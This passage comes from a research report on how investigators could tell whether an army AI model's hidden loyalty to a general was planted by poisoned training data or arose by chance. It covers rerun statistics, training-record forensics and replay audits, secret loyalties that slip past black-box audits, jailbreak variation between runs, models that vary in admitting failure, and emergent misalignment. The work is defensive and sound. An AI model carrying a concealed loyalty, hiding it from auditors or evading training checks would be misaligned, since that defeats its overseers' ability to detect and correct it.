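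Other traits barely changed between seeds. With all three, the models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. So the army cannot use the noise floor from an accuracy test and has to measure the spread of the loyalty score itself.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of runs needed in each arm:

*n* ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / difference)²

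Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, and the two constants give a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With their σ of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per arm to confirm their largest effect, of 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. The army is looking for a much larger effect, a fall from 88% to 52%, for which the formula gives two runs per arm if σ is 10 points and seven if it is 20. These figures are somewhat too low, because the formula assumes that the investigators already know σ. Three runs give only a rough estimate of it, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their true σ could lie anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7 points.

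Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compare the noise from random seeds with the effect of changing the data. They trained models on many random subsets of a dataset, using several seeds for each subset. For an image classifier, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance between subsets. For two language models, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. Pooling estimates from many subsets let them correct for the noise with as few as two seeds per subset. An experiment with three arms has far fewer estimates to pool.

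*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) illustrates how a rerun on cleaned data can mislead. The researchers trained language models to predict the results of other training runs. They found 22 records in the training data related to the test runs, removed them and retrained with the same three seeds. One model's score then fell by 0.19 on a test that contained none of those records, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to −0.08. The researchers acknowledge that their reruns cannot separate the effect of the removal from other variation in training. Retraining on the full data alongside each clean rerun would have helped them do so.

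### How many runs are enough?

Simple counts of loyal models are enough to work out what a given number of runs can show. Suppose the clean-run rate is *r*. The chance that none of *n* clean reruns is loyal is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no loyal model:

95% upper bound on the clean-run rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Fisher's exact test instead tests whether the arms differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose all three full reruns are loyal and none of the three clean ones is. If the dialogues made no difference, the three loyal models would be equally likely to be any three of the six. There are 20 ways to pick three models from six, so the chance that the loyal three are exactly the full reruns is 1/20.

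| Runs per arm | Upper bound on the clean-run rate if no clean rerun is loyal | Fisher's one-sided *p* if every full rerun is also loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1/2 |
| 3 | 63% | 1/20 |
| 5 | 45% | 1/252 |
| 10 | 26% | 1/184,756 |
| 20 | 14% | less than one in 100 billion |

With one run per arm, the strongest evidence of tampering is a loyal model only in the arm trained with the dialogues. If the dialogues had no effect, a single loyal model would still appear in that arm half the time. Five runs per arm can give strong evidence that the dialogues matter, but the recipe might still produce the loyalty without them almost half the time. To bring the upper bound on that rate below 5%, the developers would need 59 reruns without the dialogues, none of which produced a loyal model.

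The evidence weakens quickly if some clean reruns are also loyal. If all five full reruns and one of the five clean reruns are loyal, *p* rises from 1/252 to 1/42. With two loyal clean reruns it is 1/12, which most researchers would not accept as significant. The scores hold more information than a count of loyal and disloyal models, so investigators should report both.

Researchers who study data removal do train groups of this size when the models are small enough. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged eight retrainings to measure how much factual accuracy a model lost after they removed the most influential documents. Retraining a leading model from scratch eight times could be unaffordable.

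### Weighing planting against ambiguity

Fisher's test can show that the dialogues made a difference, but it doesn't give the probability that somebody planted the loyalty. The standard way to calculate that probability is Bayes's rule. Investigators start with the odds they would have given before the reruns that somebody planted it, then multiply them by how much more likely the results are if somebody did than if nobody did.

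Suppose that clean reruns are loyal 2% of the time if the dialogues planted the loyalty, and 30% of the time if it came from an ambiguous specification that makes some runs loyal by chance. A clean rerun would then turn out not loyal 98% of the time under the first explanation and 70% of the time under the second, so one such result favours planting by only 1.4 to 1. Five such results favour it by about 5.4 to 1, which would raise an investigator's estimate of the probability of planting from 20% to 57%.

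A loyal clean rerun appears to be much stronger evidence. Its probability is 2% if the loyalty was planted and 30% if the specification was ambiguous, a ratio of 15 to 1 against planting. That ratio holds only if the developers removed everything that mattered. Suppose there is a 20% chance they missed enough tampered material to bring the loyalty back in every clean rerun. The probability of a loyal clean rerun if the loyalty was planted is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 22%, and the ratio falls to 1.4 to 1.

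| Result | If removal was certainly complete | If there is a 20% chance that it was not |
|---|---|---|
| One clean rerun, not loyal | 1.4 to 1 for planting | 1.1 to 1 for planting |
| Five clean reruns, none loyal | 5.4 to 1 for planting | 4.3 to 1 for planting |
| One clean rerun, loyal | 15 to 1 against planting | 1.4 to 1 against planting |

Once the chance of incomplete removal exceeds about 29%, a loyal clean rerun no longer counts against planting. More clean reruns would not fix this, because they would all include the same overlooked material.

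The assumed 30% matters just as much. Perhaps half of all ambiguous recipes produce the loyalty in 60% of runs, and the other half never do. The average is still 30%, but five clean reruns without a loyal model would then favour planting by only 1.8 to 1, because a recipe of the second kind would always give that result.

Full reruns can contribute more than clean ones. If planted dialogues make 95% of full reruns loyal and an ambiguous specification makes 30% loyal with or without the dialogues, five loyal full reruns out of five favour the dialogues as the cause by more than 300 to 1. If the ambiguous specification also made 95% of runs loyal, the full reruns would do little to separate the two explanations, but the clean reruns would separate them. The army needs both kinds of rerun because it doesn't know beforehand which case applies. These odds concern whether the dialogues produced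 the loyalty, not whether anyone intended it, since a contractor who wrote deferential dialogues in good faith could have caused exactly the same results.

### How incriminating is a loyalty?

The more often ordinary training produces loyalties, the less any one of them counts as evidence of a crime. The post *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that common accidental loyalties would make planted ones easier to explain away. It describes a secret loyalty as close to the most incriminating tendency a model could have, but says that it may still be too weak as evidence to justify serious penalties. If models often had odd quirks, a loyalty to one of the developer's employees might prompt a closer look at the model but not an investigation of the employee.

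How strongly a loyalty suggests planting depends partly on how prominent the principal is in the training data. A model can easily pick up deference to a head of state or a famous general from ordinary text, but it has much less opportunity to learn deference to an obscure colonel. Suppose accidental loyalty to the commander-in-chief arises in one recipe out of 20, and accidental loyalty to a particular colonel in one out of 10,000. Loyalty to the colonel is then 500 times less likely to arise by accident. Clean reruns can help investigators measure these rates instead of guessing them, if they also test the reruns for loyalty to other officers. If clean models tend to favour whichever general appears most often in the exercise records, loyalty to that general is weak evidence that anyone planted it.

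By contrast, the post's author considers a loyalty more incriminating if it seems designed to escape notice, as it would if the army's model favoured the general only when an order contained an unusual phrase. An employee might claim that they built a disloyal model for research and that its transcripts leaked into the training data by mistake, but the author doubts that this excuse would survive scrutiny. However, concealment does not prove that a loyalty was planted, because a capable model with an accidental loyalty might also learn to hide it. Someone planting a loyalty could make it look accidental by choosing a famous principal and not hiding the preference. Auditors would find such a loyalty more easily, but they would have more trouble showing that someone had planted it.

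## The view that the original run should be checked instead of repeated

Reruns estimate what would have happened if the developers had trained the army's model differently. But if somebody planted the loyalty, they changed a particular file or system at a particular time. On this view, investigators should look for evidence of that change before they pay for new training.

### Traces of tampering

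The main argument, made in *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, is that a planted loyalty is more likely to leave incriminating traces than one that arose by accident. An accidental loyalty arises inside the training process, whereas an attacker has to reach that process from outside, for example by altering data, human ratings or weights. The defenders control the points of entry, so they can guard them and record what passes through. An intrusion may leave traces in logs, the data, the commit history (the record of who changed which lines of code, and when) and differences between saved sets of weights.

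In the army's case, the commit history should show who edited the reward code and which colleague approved the edit. For the contractor's dialogues, investigators can compare hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the hash of the file used in training doesn't match that of the file the contractor delivered, somebody altered the dialogues in between, and the contractor may be innocent. Investigators can also compare the hash of the deployed weights with that of the final checkpoint. If they differ, the weights were changed after training.

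Banerjee and Aarne list the records such an investigation needs. Developers should keep datasets in storage that nobody can overwrite, log every filter and alteration they apply, and require several people to authorise a change. Outside suppliers should document who handled their data. For text from the internet, developers should record its web address and the date they collected it.

Records of where the training data came from matter because some attackers never touch the developer's systems. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne, DeepSeek-R1 was trained on that text, which let users get past the model's safety guardrails. The text would have arrived through ordinary data collection, so DeepSeek's access logs would probably have looked normal. Investigators would have had to trace the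 documents to their source.

### Davidson's three plans

The checks investigators can run depend on what the developer did before anyone suspected a problem. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough Forethought research note from January 2026, Davidson distinguishes three levels of preparation. At all three levels, the company audits its finished models for hidden goals by testing their behaviour and examining their internal workings. The levels differ in two other precautions.

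| | Can someone swap the deployed model for another? | Does the company keep a tamper-proof record of all training data? | What investigators could check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | No | Yes | The deployed model and everything it trained on |
| **Plan B** | No | No | The deployed model, and whatever data happens to survive |
| **Plan C** | Yes | No | Possibly not even whether the deployed model is the one the company audited |

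Davidson suspected that the leading companies were following Plan C. Under that plan, an attacker does not need to poison a training run. It would probably be easier to fine-tune or prompt a separate copy to be loyal and replace the audited model with it. Rerunning the recorded recipe would then not reproduce the loyalty.

Davidson expects Plan B to be insufficient in the long run, because an attacker could still add data that nobody tracks. Companies might adopt it temporarily while they build the systems for Plan A. Davidson thinks they will more likely than not have Plan A in place by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, since very capable AI could help with the engineering. Even so, Davidson would devote about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. Under Plan C, the problem is security, which better auditing methods cannot solve.

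### What an exact replay can settle

Training records are most useful if someone can test them against the model. *OVIG* (2026) notes that a model's final behaviour does not establish that the developer followed the declared training process. Replaying the training gives more direct evidence. In a replay, investigators repeat the original run from its records, with the same data, code, settings and seed, and compare the resulting weights with the deployed ones.

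If every number matches and the investigators ran the replay with software they trust, then no undeclared change to the data, code or weights shaped the deployed model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues designed the language model in *OPEN-1B* (2026) for this kind of check. They released the training data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps of pretraining and a hash for every step. Since replaying the whole run on one machine is impractical, volunteers can each replay individual steps and together cover all of it. A backdoor that relied on undisclosed data would show up as a mismatch.

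Shavit explained in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that an exact match is hard to fake because data, settings and seed almost completely determine a model's weights. If a developer must supply a training record that reproduces the weights, and inspectors can recognise a forged one, the developer has to reveal the data actually used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* for any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of what data produced a model. An attacker facing such a check would have to declare the poisoned data, and investigators could then read it.

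They would still have to decide how to interpret it. As Donaghy and colleagues point out, a successful audit does not remove biases from a model, though it shows the auditor exactly which data could have introduced them. The contractor's dialogues are part of the declared recipe, so a replay would match whether the contractor slanted them on purpose, followed a careless brief, or based them on real correspondence in which officers deferred to the general. It would also match if the rest of the recipe was enough to produce the loyalty without the dialogues, because a replay always uses the full recipe.

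A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match. The developers of *TabOmics* (2026), a small model for biological data, published the settings and seeds of their runs but warn that rerunning the recipes will not reproduce the released weights bit for bit. They had not set up their graphics processors for exact repetition, and for some stages they had not fixed a second seed that affected the artificial training data. The weights would therefore differ even though nobody had tampered with anything. A mismatch may only mean that the developers did not plan for replay from the start.

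Investigators can also replay a sample of the steps. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, consider a client who pays an untrusted company to fine-tune a model. The company seals its records before the auditor chooses which steps to check, so it cannot tidy up the chosen ones. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor picks *s* steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is:

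1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With ten checks in a run of 200 steps, the chance of catching at least one false step is 5% if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. A small sample can therefore miss a brief intrusion, so investigators who suspect a particular stage should check every step in it.

Xia and colleagues tested the system on a model with 7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned for 100 steps. They falsified a reported measurement at two steps and skipped the weight update at a third. A random selection of ten steps included two of these three. The auditing program accepted the first seven steps it checked and rejected the eighth, where the record gave the size of the weight change as zero and the replay gave about 0.085. The program stopped there, but separate checks aimed at the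 other two false steps caught both. The system does not cover harmful data that the company declared, and passing the audit shows only that the checked steps agree with the records.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that lets a verifier check whether a training run used a given example. At each training step, the software adds a signed entry to a permanent record, with a compact fingerprint of the weights and of the data used, and it occasionally replays a step to check it. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the software slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. With such a record, the army could establish whether the contractor's dialogues entered the run. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter the program that signs the entries.

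### Searching the model and searching the data

The case for records is stronger if examining the finished model often fails. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this by training versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. The models encouraged users to act on extreme views when doing so would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

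In new test conversations that met these conditions, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the user's extreme views, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models through conversation alone, without examining their weights (a "black-box" audit). They gave the auditors five levels of prior knowledge.

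| Level | What the auditors knew | Highest detection rate for any technique on the three main models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the circumstances that bring out the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the name of the principal | 17% |
| 5 | The circumstances and the principal | Not an audit in the usual sense, since only confirmation remained |

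The detection rates cover five techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its answer for it, each tried 30 times per model and level. Petri, an automated auditing agent, did little better, and its scores did not reliably distinguish the loyal models from untrained ones until level 5. Even at that level, human reviewers found the loyal behaviour in only 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations with the three trained models, and they also saw loyal-looking answers, which were false alarms, in 70% of its conversations with the smallest untrained model.

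Substituting other names helped. Used with full knowledge, the five techniques brought out the behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter model 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% for four other politicians. The army's investigators did something similar when they swapped the names of the two headquarters. They already know the principal and the circumstances, so they are at level 5. Ordinary questioning would probably have missed the preference if nobody had staged a dispute between the headquarters.

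Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on poisoned examples diluted with ordinary conversations. They took 100 random conversations from each dataset and had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them | Precision | How often the trained model showed the loyalty |
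|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 61.5% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 64.5% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 55.5% |

Precision fell as the poison became rarer, while the loyalty persisted. The counts are so small that, by Fisher's exact test, a fall from 5 in 7 to 1 in 3 would occur by chance about one time in three. Precision should fall somewhat anyway, because harmless conversations that look suspicious make up a larger share of the flagged conversations as poisoned ones become rarer. At the lowest concentration, a conversation rated 5 was still about ten times as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random. Lamerton and Roger argue that finding a single poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

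The inspection also gave the top rating to only five poisoned conversations, when a random 100 from the first dataset should contain about 12. In pretraining data, where the poisoned share could be far smaller, a sample of 100 would probably contain none. The army's reviewers, by contrast, could read the contractor's whole batch. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker might also use data that looks innocent.

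Marks and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One side trained a model with a hidden objective, and teams of auditors with different degrees of access tried to discover it. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Auditors could recover the objective with sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into components that people can interpret. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* cites the same experiment as proof that forensic traces can work, because auditors identified the hidden goal after they found the training data that had implanted it.

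These auditors had to discover the model's preference, while the army already knows the preference and is asking where it came from. Finding the data helps with both questions, because a file's content can reveal the preference and its source can help explain how it got there. The auditing game was also designed to have a culprit, but when a loyalty arises from an ambiguous instruction, there may be no file that explains it.

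### Custody, gaps and cause

Checking the original run requires trusting the people who control its records. Sealing a log prevents later edits, but the entries may have been false from the start. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends that nobody, including executives, should have automatic access to the training process. The army could ask the developer to deposit hashes of the data, code and checkpoints with it during training. If anyone at the company later altered those files, they would no longer match the hashes.

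Many developers don't have such records and cannot create them afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne describe all the main defences as underdeveloped, and many of the security measures slow developers down. Storage is another obstacle. If training keeps 12 bytes for each parameter, a full snapshot of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 840 gigabytes, and 100,000 snapshots would need 84 petabytes. Donaghy and colleagues saved a hash at every step and a full checkpoint only occasionally, which takes far less space but means that investigators have to replay the steps in between.

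The value of a clean record depends on how likely the records were to reveal tampering. Suppose thorough records would reveal an irregularity in 90% of tampered runs and 5% of honest ones. Finding one would then favour tampering by 18 to 1, and finding none would favour an innocent explanation by 9.5 to 1. Patchy records might reveal an irregularity in 30% of tampered runs and 20% of honest ones. Finding one would then favour tampering by only 1.5 to 1, and finding none would favour an innocent explanation by about 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

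Even proof of an intrusion would not show that it caused the loyalty. Suppose the logs show that somebody added 300 unauthorised dialogues praising the general to the fine-tuning data. The attempt may have failed. According to the post on schemer motivations, an attacker has to give the model one specific goal and be confident that the model has adopted it, and developers themselves struggle with a version of this problem. The model might have learned nothing from the dialogues and acquired its loyalty from the exercise records. In Rosser and Lee's failed removals, the examples that looked most responsible for a habit often turned out to be unnecessary.

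### Dividing the work between records and reruns

To say that tampering caused the loyalty, the army needs to check the records for an unauthorised change and use reruns to establish whether that change made the model loyal. The table applies when the records are complete, full reruns usually produce a loyal model, and there are enough reruns to rule out chance.

| | Clean reruns are rarely loyal | Clean reruns are usually loyal |
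|---|---|---|
| **The records show an unauthorised change, which the clean reruns leave out** | Somebody changed the training, and the change produced the loyalty | Somebody changed the training, but the recipe produces the loyalty without the change |
| **The records show that the developers approved everything** | Approved material produced the loyalty, and investigators must ask whether its author acted in good faith | The rest of the recipe produces the loyalty |

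If the developers approved the dialogues and clean reruns are rarely loyal, neither method can show what the contractor intended. Investigators would have to look at the written brief, earlier drafts, messages and payments. A message from the general's headquarters asking for the deferential scenes would be better evidence of intent than any number of further training runs.

It makes sense to examine the records first. They may reveal a suspect ingredient nobody had considered, and the developers need an accurate list of what went into the original run before they can leave anything out of a new one. Small gaps in that list matter less for a clean rerun than for a replay, because the developers compare how the models behave and don't need identical weights. If the logs are missing but the data and code survive, the developers can still use reruns to test whether the dialogues matter, but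 not to identify who added them.

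## How much behaviour differs between runs of the same recipe

The three views first disagree about how much chance changes a model's loyalties from run to run. If two runs of one recipe nearly always produce models with the same loyalties, a single clean rerun comes close to showing what would have happened without the contractor's dialogues. If the runs often disagree, the army needs groups of reruns and has more reason to start with the records. The evidence comes from dispositions other than loyalty, such as gender stereotypes, vulnerability to particular attacks and willingness to admit a failure.

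### Models that match in accuracy and differ elsewhere

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave an early warning that runs of the same recipe can differ. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added layer that outputs the judgment. On ordinary test sentences, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

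McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences that defeat a common shortcut, assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever it uses the same words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences with subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% depending on the seed. On passive sentences, almost every copy used the shortcut, and none got more than 4% right.

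McCoy and colleagues suspect that many different sets of weights fit the training examples equally well, so small accidents determine which set a run ends up with. Later work on the same 100 copies, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. The copies that made some use of grammar and the copies that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins, which are low-error regions in the space of possible weights.

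Some results are nearly all or nothing from one run to the next. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained image models to tell whether two objects are the same, using five seeds for each design. One design worked almost perfectly on unfamiliar kinds of object with four seeds but much worse with the fifth. If loyalty varies in this way, the average score across reruns might not be close to the score of any single rerun.

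D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the general problem underspecification. A recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data but may behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural fault, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Retraining would probably repeat that fault, because the marks predicted the right answer in the training pictures.

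The same distinction separates the two innocent explanations of the army's model. If the general's headquarters dominated the exercise records, the fault would be structural and most runs should share it, while records that favour neither side would leave the recipe underspecified.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated versions the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well at the task, but they differed in how closely their ratings followed gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between the gender associations in a model's ratings and the real share of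 women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a model's accuracy did not predict this correlation well.

The army therefore can't use ordinary performance tests to determine whether a full rerun has reproduced the original model. The new model might match the old one at summarising reports and drafting orders but still treat the two headquarters alike.

### Which attacks work, and how often

The most detailed comparison of the effects of seeds and data concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it has learned to refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took models from three pretraining seeds for each of 25 recipes that differed in their pretraining data. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models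 with 1 billion parameters each. They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often each prompt worked.

The researchers then compared the models in pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the prompts that often work on one model also often work on the other. They corrected the correlations for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. The last column of the table covers attack templates, which are wordings that an attacker can wrap around any harmful request.

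| What the two models share | Correlation between the prompts that work | If a prompt works at least 90% of the time on one model, how often the same is true of the other | How often a template's lead of 10 to 20 points over another reverses on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
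| Neither recipe nor pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Most of the difference between runs came from changing the pretraining seed, and changing the data as well added little. The best of 91 templates on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. Using the pattern of successful prompts, the researchers could match all 75 pretraining runs with a second model built on the same run. They identified the recipe behind a model from an unfamiliar run in 24 of 50 cases.

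How often a model gives way overall depends more on the data. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in that rate to the recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the safety training. These shares are uncertain, and the recipe's could be anywhere from 12% to 70%. A researcher who compared two recipes' overall rates using one model from each would still put them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. A single model's rate is typically 3.4 points from its recipe's average, and recipes typically differ from one another by about as much. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduces the error to 2.0 points.

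The army could likewise measure how often a model favours the general or record the disputes in which it does so. The jailbreak results suggest that the list of disputes would depend more on the particular run than on the contractor's dialogues. If the original model sided with the general in disputes about fuel supplies and a clean rerun does so in disputes about troop movements, investigators should not conclude that the dialogues caused the loyalty over fuel. The overall rate of favouring the general is a safer basis for comparing the experiment's arms.

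The results also bear on where a rerun should start. If the army's developers start from the existing base model, all their reruns will share a pretraining run, like the pairs in the first row of the table, and will probably agree with one another more than models with separate pretraining runs. This makes the effect of the dialogues easier to see, but the clean-run rate will then apply only to this base model and not to the whole recipe. If a chance event in pretraining left the base model inclined towards the general, every clean rerun might be loyal, and investigators would blame the recipe even though another pretraining run of the same recipe might have produced an impartial model. This limit matters more to a developer about to pretrain a successor than to a disciplinary board.

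Chang and colleagues used a language model to judge which answers were refusals. It missed many of them, so the jailbreaks' average success rate came out at 53%, where a corrected estimate is 28%. Their own blind labels for four of the models showed a similar gap between pairs with a shared pretraining run and pairs without one. A more important limit for the army is that the safety training stopped before reinforcement learning, which adds its own randomness.

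### Behaviour that the reward leaves open

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, ran the reinforcement learning stage 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so that it often admitted when an attempt had failed. In each run, they then trained it further with a reward for solving the puzzle and none for admitting failure.

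The finished models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the puzzles. When they failed, the most candid model admitted it 90.3% of the time and the least candid 25.7%. The average admission rate across the runs was 62.8%, close to the 67.7% before reinforcement learning, with ten runs above the starting figure and ten below. The average alone would suggest that reinforcement learning had little effect on candour, but a single run could show a large rise or a large fall.

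| Model | Runs | Failures admitted | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 25.7% to 90.3% | 34.0% to 49.0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 7.2% to 90.3% | 37.5% to 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8 | 5.6% to 62.8% | 30.2% to 61.9% |

The researchers prompted the 32-billion-parameter model to admit failures rather than fine-tuning it to do so. Its figures come from a cautious automatic detector, and a blind reading of the answers put the range at 17.3% to 100%. The model's success rate also varied widely, so it is weaker evidence that candour is less stable than ability. Smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi model families did not show the large spread.

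On the scale used in the army's example, the standard deviation of candour between runs was 18.9 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 28.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter version. The whole effect of the dialogues in that example was 36 points. If loyalty varied as much as candour and the results followed a bell curve, two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least 36 points about 18% of the time with the smaller standard deviation and 36% of the time with the larger.

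Feng and colleagues then asked whether admitting failure was a special case. They trained models on examples that included the phrase "Thanks for the question", with nothing in the prompt to determine when to use it. After reinforcement learning, one run never used the phrase and another used it 90% of the time. In a second version, every prompt ended with one of two markers, and the examples used the phrase only with the first marker. Halfway through training, all 20 runs followed this rule perfectly, and 19 still did at the end. The use of a nonsense sentence that appeared in the examples only after failures was also fairly stable.

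Feng and colleagues did not study attribution, but their experiment suggests that a disposition should recur in nearly every run if training ties it to an explicit rule, and vary between runs if the specification leaves it open. If someone wrote training dialogues in which the assistant obeys the general whenever two headquarters disagree, most full reruns should produce a model loyal to the general. If nobody planted anything and the phrase "the lawful commander" left the matter open, some full reruns should produce a model that sides with the general and others should not.

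Variation between full reruns doesn't rule out that the contractor planted the loyalty. The researchers deliberately put the polite phrase into the training examples in both versions, but without a rule it appeared at rates from 0% to 90%. A contractor could likewise write dialogues full of respect for the general that never mention a dispute, and the resulting loyalty might appear in only some runs. A loyalty that appears in every full rerun doesn't prove planting either, because BERT had trouble with passive sentences every time and nobody had planted that.

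Comparing the full reruns with clean ones helps with both problems, but the odds depend on what the contractor planted. The earlier calculation assumed that planted dialogues make 95% of full reruns loyal. The experiment with markers makes that figure plausible for a planted rule, but it would be too high for a planted hint. If the contractor planted a hint, all five full reruns would be less likely to turn out loyal.

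The amount of variation also depends on settings unrelated to the suspect data. Feng and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged the model from drifting away from its starting behaviour on puzzles it failed. The standard deviation of candour fell from 18.9 to 8.9 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 28.1 to 9.0 in the 7-billion-parameter model. If the army's developers added such a penalty to make their reruns more consistent, they would be testing a different recipe. If the original training already had one, the reruns need it too.

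### Emergent misalignment

A loyalty might also arise as a side effect of training on something else. The best-known such side effect is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Researchers first described it in 2025, after they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that, in unrelated conversations, it expressed a wish to harm people.

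Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tried to reproduce the effect in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds for each. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, scored significantly worse after insecure code with both seeds. Three others did so with only one seed.

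Two seeds are too few to say how often the effect appears in any one model. In the three models with mixed results, scores moved in the same direction with both seeds. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, scored 0.99 points worse with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 points worse with the other. Both seeds may have produced the same modest effect, with only one result passing the threshold for significance.

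The type of training data made a clearer difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 showed misalignment on the same test. They point out that the test includes questions about safety and harm, which are much closer to bad medical advice than to bad code. The contractor's dialogues resemble the medical case because they show officers deferring to the person the model favours. If the dialogues caused the loyalty, it should appear fairly reliably in full reruns. A loyalty that arose indirectly, say from training the model to answer senior officers faster, would probably be less predictable.

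Other work suggests that emergent misalignment depends little on the path that training takes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which set how strongly each step changes the weights. They looked for a run that had learned the advice equally well but behaved much better in general, but found none. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they asked the models more questions. In most of their experiments, the better a model had learned the bad advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere. This is some evidence that when the training data pushes a model strongly enough towards a behaviour, different training paths produce the same result, though changing the schedule is not the same as changing the seed.

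Some variation that looks like chance may come from incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist later attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, further risky advice misaligned the model again. In the army's case, the dialogues the developers remove in a control-removal rerun should therefore resemble the contractor's in length and style. Otherwise, the two arms may differ for reasons unrelated to the general.

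### Evidence that runs agree

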